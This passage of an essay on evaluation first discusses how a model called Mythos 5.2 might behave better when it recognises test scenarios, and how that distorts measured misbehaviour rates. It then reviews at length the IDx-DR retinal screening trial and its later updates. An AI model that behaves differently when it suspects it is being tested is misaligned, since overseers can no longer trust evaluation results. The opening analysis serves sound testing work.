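Here a is the share of scenarios that the model treats as tests, r_test is how often it misbehaves in those, and r_real is how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. People who use the model need to know r_real. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, a measured rate of 3.1% is compatible with very different values of r_real.

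| Share of scenarios the model treats as tests | r_real if the measured rate is 3.1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 92% | 39% |

Awareness alone could explain the whole fall from 39% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the scenarios as artificial and Mythos 5 recognised none. The audit figure of 43% is far lower, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. But the audit used different scenarios, and the share in this test could be higher. Awareness could also bias the result in the opposite direction, if a model takes more liberties in a situation it believes to be artificial.

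If the new model recognises more of the old scenarios as tests, repeating the old test provides less information about how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. A paired comparison has the same problem, because a scenario that only one version identifies as a test is not the same case for both. A larger sample would measure the mixture of the two kinds of behaviour more precisely but would not separate them.

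To separate the two effects, testers can run each scenario in two matched versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and report the difference along with the rate. They also need new scenarios for each model, because descriptions of earlier tests may have entered its training data. Finally, they need records of real use to check whether r_real is as low as estimated from the tests.

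## A retinal screening device measured, changed and remeasured

Public documents cover most of this procedure for IDx-DR, because its developers published the original trial and the FDA released a summary for each authorisation. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye, and the software gives one of three outputs: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised to give a result without requiring a doctor to interpret the images.

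The learned component has two parts. An image-quality classifier checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough and prompts the operator to retake them if not. A diagnostic algorithm then looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and combines them into one result per patient. The company later replaced the image-quality classifier.

### The 2018 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary-care practices to test IDx-DR. The people operating the device had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If three attempts at a photograph failed, the operators widened the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times.

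A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes with a different camera. Three readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the device's output, and the majority decided each eye's grade. The worse eye determined the patient's grade, so each patient counted as one trial.

The company, IDx, paid for the study, and Abràmoff was one of its directors and shareholders. To prevent interference, an outside contractor locked the software, including its cut-off, before the first patient took part. The contractor also withheld the images and results from the company until the database was final.

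Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures. Of those, 40 had no usable reference grading and 33 got no result from the device, which left 819.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 173 of 198 with the disease | 556 of 621 without it |
| Observed value | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Primary result (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |
| Published endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
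| Null hypothesis | 75% | 77.5% |

During the trial, the practices began to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough cases. The statistical model behind the primary results corrects specificity for this change in recruitment, but not sensitivity. Poor control tends to produce more severe disease, which is easier to detect, so sensitivity among ordinary clinic patients could be lower than 87%. There was no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity in the model, but with only 25 missed cases, only a large effect would have been detectable.

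### Did the device meet 85%?

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the device exceeded its "superiority endpoints", including 85% for sensitivity. In its 2018 summary, which the company Innolitics reproduces in full in *IDx-DR*, the FDA calls 85% a performance threshold. However, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8%, which is below that threshold.

The explanation is in the trial's methods. The null hypotheses were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the values assumed when calculating how many patients the trial needed. To succeed, the trial had to reject both null hypotheses, each at the 2.5% significance level, and it did so easily. It also showed convincingly that the device's specificity is above 82.5%, but it did not show that the sensitivity is above 85%.

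The exact binomial bound gives the number of cases the device had to detect for each possible claim.

| Claim about sensitivity | Detections needed among 198 patients |
|---|---|
| True value above 75% | 161 |
| Measured value above 85% | 169 |
| True value above 85% | 179 |

The device detected 173 of the patients with the disease. Meeting the middle requirement is weak evidence, because a device with a true sensitivity of 82% would meet it about one time in eight. With a neutral Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability that the true sensitivity exceeds 85% is about 80%. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a study would need about 2,300 patients with the disease, and therefore more than 9,000 participants, to have an 85% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%.

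One can reasonably argue for accepting a device on the weaker claim. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. They also note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so a device that misses 18% of cases could still save the sight of many people who would otherwise not be examined. However, a safety engineer would want the hypotheses derived from a tolerable number of delayed treatments, and the paper instead attributes them to "anticipated enrollment numbers" and regulatory requirements.

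### Missing gradings and missing results

Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the device was wrong about all 40 participants without a reference grading. Sensitivity falls to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which is still above the lower limit of 75%. But the interval looks too narrow. At most 238 people could count as diseased in this calculation, and an ordinary binomial interval for that number runs from about 75% to 86%, so in the worst case the device only just reaches the lower limit.

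The FDA's summary gives the same percentages for a different calculation, in which 35 ungraded participants all have the disease, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

Of the 33 people without a device result, 10 had the disease. Counting these 10 as misses gives a sensitivity of 173/208, or 83%. Under the device's labelling, however, clinics must retest or refer patients without a result. If all 33 are referred to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with the disease are referred, or 88%, but the other 23 of the 33 are referred without having it.

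### From 97% in the laboratory to 87% in the clinic

An almost identical version of the system had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so the share of missed cases was about four times as high in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest three likely causes but do not measure the effect of each.

One cause is the reference standard. In the laboratory, experts had judged the same photographs as the software, so neither could find disease outside the picture. The trial's reference images covered more than twice as much of the retina. Another cause is the quality of the photographs, which newly trained clinic staff took. The last is the mix of patients, because the trial enrolled them as they came instead of selecting them afterwards.

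Even the better reference missed some disease. A scan of retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the readers had recognised only 6 of these cases from the photographs. The device flagged 16 of the 19. When the reference includes the scan, the device's sensitivity is 85.9%.

The trial's definition of disease began at level 35 of the standard severity scale. The device detected everyone at or above level 43, so all the cases it missed were below that level. It also detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease, judged from the photographs, threatened their sight. These figures are more reassuring for patient safety than the overall sensitivity, although 38 people is a small sample.

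### The conditions attached to the authorisation

The FDA created a new device category for IDx-DR, with conditions that also apply to later products of this type. Manufacturers must test under the expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. They may not treat several images from one patient as independent without justification. They also need a protocol that defines which technical changes are large enough to affect safety or effectiveness. None of the conditions sets a minimum sensitivity.

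To measure variation, three operators using two cameras photographed each of 24 people ten times. All but one of the 235 usable sets of images gave the same result as the person's other sets.

This consistency weakens the FDA's argument that, because retinopathy progresses slowly, later screenings would offer further chances to detect a missed case. If misses were independent, two screenings would both miss only 1.6% of cases. But a device that nearly always gives the same result for the same eye will probably miss an unchanged case again. Later screenings therefore protect patients mainly when the disease has worsened and become easier to detect, and only if patients return.

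### Ten fewer patients with a result

In June 2021 the FDA cleared a redesigned user interface with step-by-step instructions and feedback on image quality during the examination. The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, supplied no new clinical data. Its evidence was software testing and a simulated-use study, in which people new to the system took adequate photographs. In its summary for that application, also reproduced as Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the company states that the changes "do not affect clinical performance".

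Version 2.3 followed in June 2022. It had a new image-quality classifier, ran faster and marked each photograph with a green tick or a red cross. According to Digital Diagnostics' summary for the FDA, reproduced as Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company ran the new version on stored images from the 2018 trial and compared it with the version used in the trial. The test covered the 850 participants who had both images and a reference grading.

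| | Trial version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a result, final images | 819 (96.35%) | 809 (95.18%) |
| Patients given a result, first images | 533 (62.7%) | 552 (64.9%) |
| Sensitivity | 173/198 (87.37%) | 171/195 (87.69%) |
| Specificity | 556/621 (89.53%) | 553/614 (90.07%) |
| No result, with the disease | 5 | 8 |
| No result, without the disease | 26 | 33 |

The new version gave a result to ten fewer patients. It detected two fewer people with the disease, but its sensitivity was higher because the calculation excluded three more people who had the disease. The denominators show that each version was scored on its own set of patients, although the summary describes the percentages as covering participants whom both versions could diagnose.

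If the diagnostic algorithm stayed the same, the ten lost results were two correct detections, three correct all-clears, one miss and four false alarms. Half of them were wrong, compared with 11% of all results from the trial version. This suggests that the new classifier is better at rejecting photographs that lead to errors. But these are net figures, so the new version may have rejected more than ten patients whom the old one accepted, and accepted others whom the old one rejected. A table pairing each patient's results from the two versions would have shown whether it did.

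For patients, the difference is small. If clinics refer everyone without a result, the number of people with the disease who see a specialist rises from 178 to 179 of 203, and unnecessary referrals rise from 91 to 94 of 647. If people without a result go home, the number who leave with undetected disease rises from 30 to 32.

The summary lists 31 patients without a result, 5 of whom had the disease, while the trial paper lists 33, 10 of whom had it. Explaining the difference would require the patient-level data.

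### Which criterion governed the change?

Innolitics' copy of the 2022 summary lists sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients given a result as the three main endpoints. It gives no acceptance threshold or non-inferiority margin for any of them and concludes only that the results support "substantial equivalence" between the two versions.

The 2018 documents contain one possible threshold, in the usability test plan, which required untrained operators to obtain adequate photographs from at least 80% of patients. Version 2.3 meets this comfortably, but so would a version that left 160 of the 850 patients without a result, more than five times as many as before. The criterion was suitable for deciding whether clinic staff could use the camera at all, but it is too lenient for judging an update.

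A non-inferiority margin would have been more useful. The measured loss is 1.2 percentage points. Its upper 95% bound is between 1.8 and 2.8 points, depending on how many patients got a result from only one version, which could be from 10 to 72. Version 2.3 would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 1.5.

### What a replay leaves out

Stored photographs are well suited to testing a diagnostic algorithm because it does not affect how the operator takes them. The quality classifier does affect this. During the trial, the old classifier determined when the operator could stop, so the stored images depend on its output.

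If a patient's first set of photographs passed the old classifier, the operator stopped, so no second set exists. If the new classifier rejects that first set, the replay counts the patient as having no result. In a clinic, the operator would try again and might well succeed, so the figure of 95.18% could be too low.

It is more worrying that, for at least 19 patients, the new classifier accepted a first set of photographs that the old one had rejected. In a clinic, the operator would now stop there, and the diagnosis would be based on that set. But the reported sensitivity and specificity come from the final set, which the operator often took after widening the pupils. If the first photographs are worse, the replay makes version 2.3 look more accurate than it would be in use. The summary gives no sensitivity or specificity for the first set.

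If the company kept all of each patient's attempts, it could have reduced this problem by replaying them in order and scoring the first set that the new classifier accepted. The outcome would then be unknown only for patients whose stored attempts were all rejected. Resolving the rest of the problem requires new patients. If the true share of patients given a result is 96%, about 400 patients would be enough for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 93%. This test would take fairly little work, because nobody has to grade the images to count how many patients get a result. The simulated-use study for version 2.3 involved live operators, but the summary does not report how often they succeeded.

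Reusing the trial data also added no new evidence, and the interval for the new version's sensitivity, from 82.2% to 92.0%, still includes 85%. The photographs came from the same ten practices and were five years old. The company could have studied them after the trial ended, and the summary does not identify the images used to train the new classifier. If the training images included trial images, the comparison is biased towards version 2.3. If they did not, reusing the data once to measure three endpoints probably introduces little bias.

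### Results from clinics

Version 2.3 appears to be the latest that the FDA has cleared. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists two clearances for the company in this category, which matches those of 2021 and 2022. The product is now called LumineticsCore, according to the current version of Digital Diagnostics' 2018 announcement, *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA’s first ever clearance*.

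Recent field studies come from a German diabetes hospital, where the device grades retinopathy in four steps. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested it on 875 patients without using eye drops or letting operators retake photographs that the software had rejected. The device gave a result for 63.4% of patients, close to the 62.7% for first images in the American trial, so most of the apparent decline from 96% may come from leaving out the drops and repeat attempts. The patients also differed, since some had already been treated for retinopathy, which puts them outside the device's authorised use in the United States.

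The operator also affected how many examinations were unusable. One medical student's share of unusable examinations fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but was 19% after a break of more than six months. In the American trial, training took place shortly before recruitment, so a clinic that screens patients only occasionally may do worse.

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,716 patients from the same hospital over a longer period. Of these, 313 had more than mild retinopathy. The device detected 165 of them, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result, but 52.7% among all patients when those without a result were counted as missed. If the hospital referred everyone without a result, 295 of the 313 (94%) would see a specialist.

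Of the 1,716 patients, 900 would be referred, 571 of them only because they had no result. For a clinic working under these conditions, reducing the number of patients without a result would save more specialist appointments than any improvement in the diagnostic algorithm.
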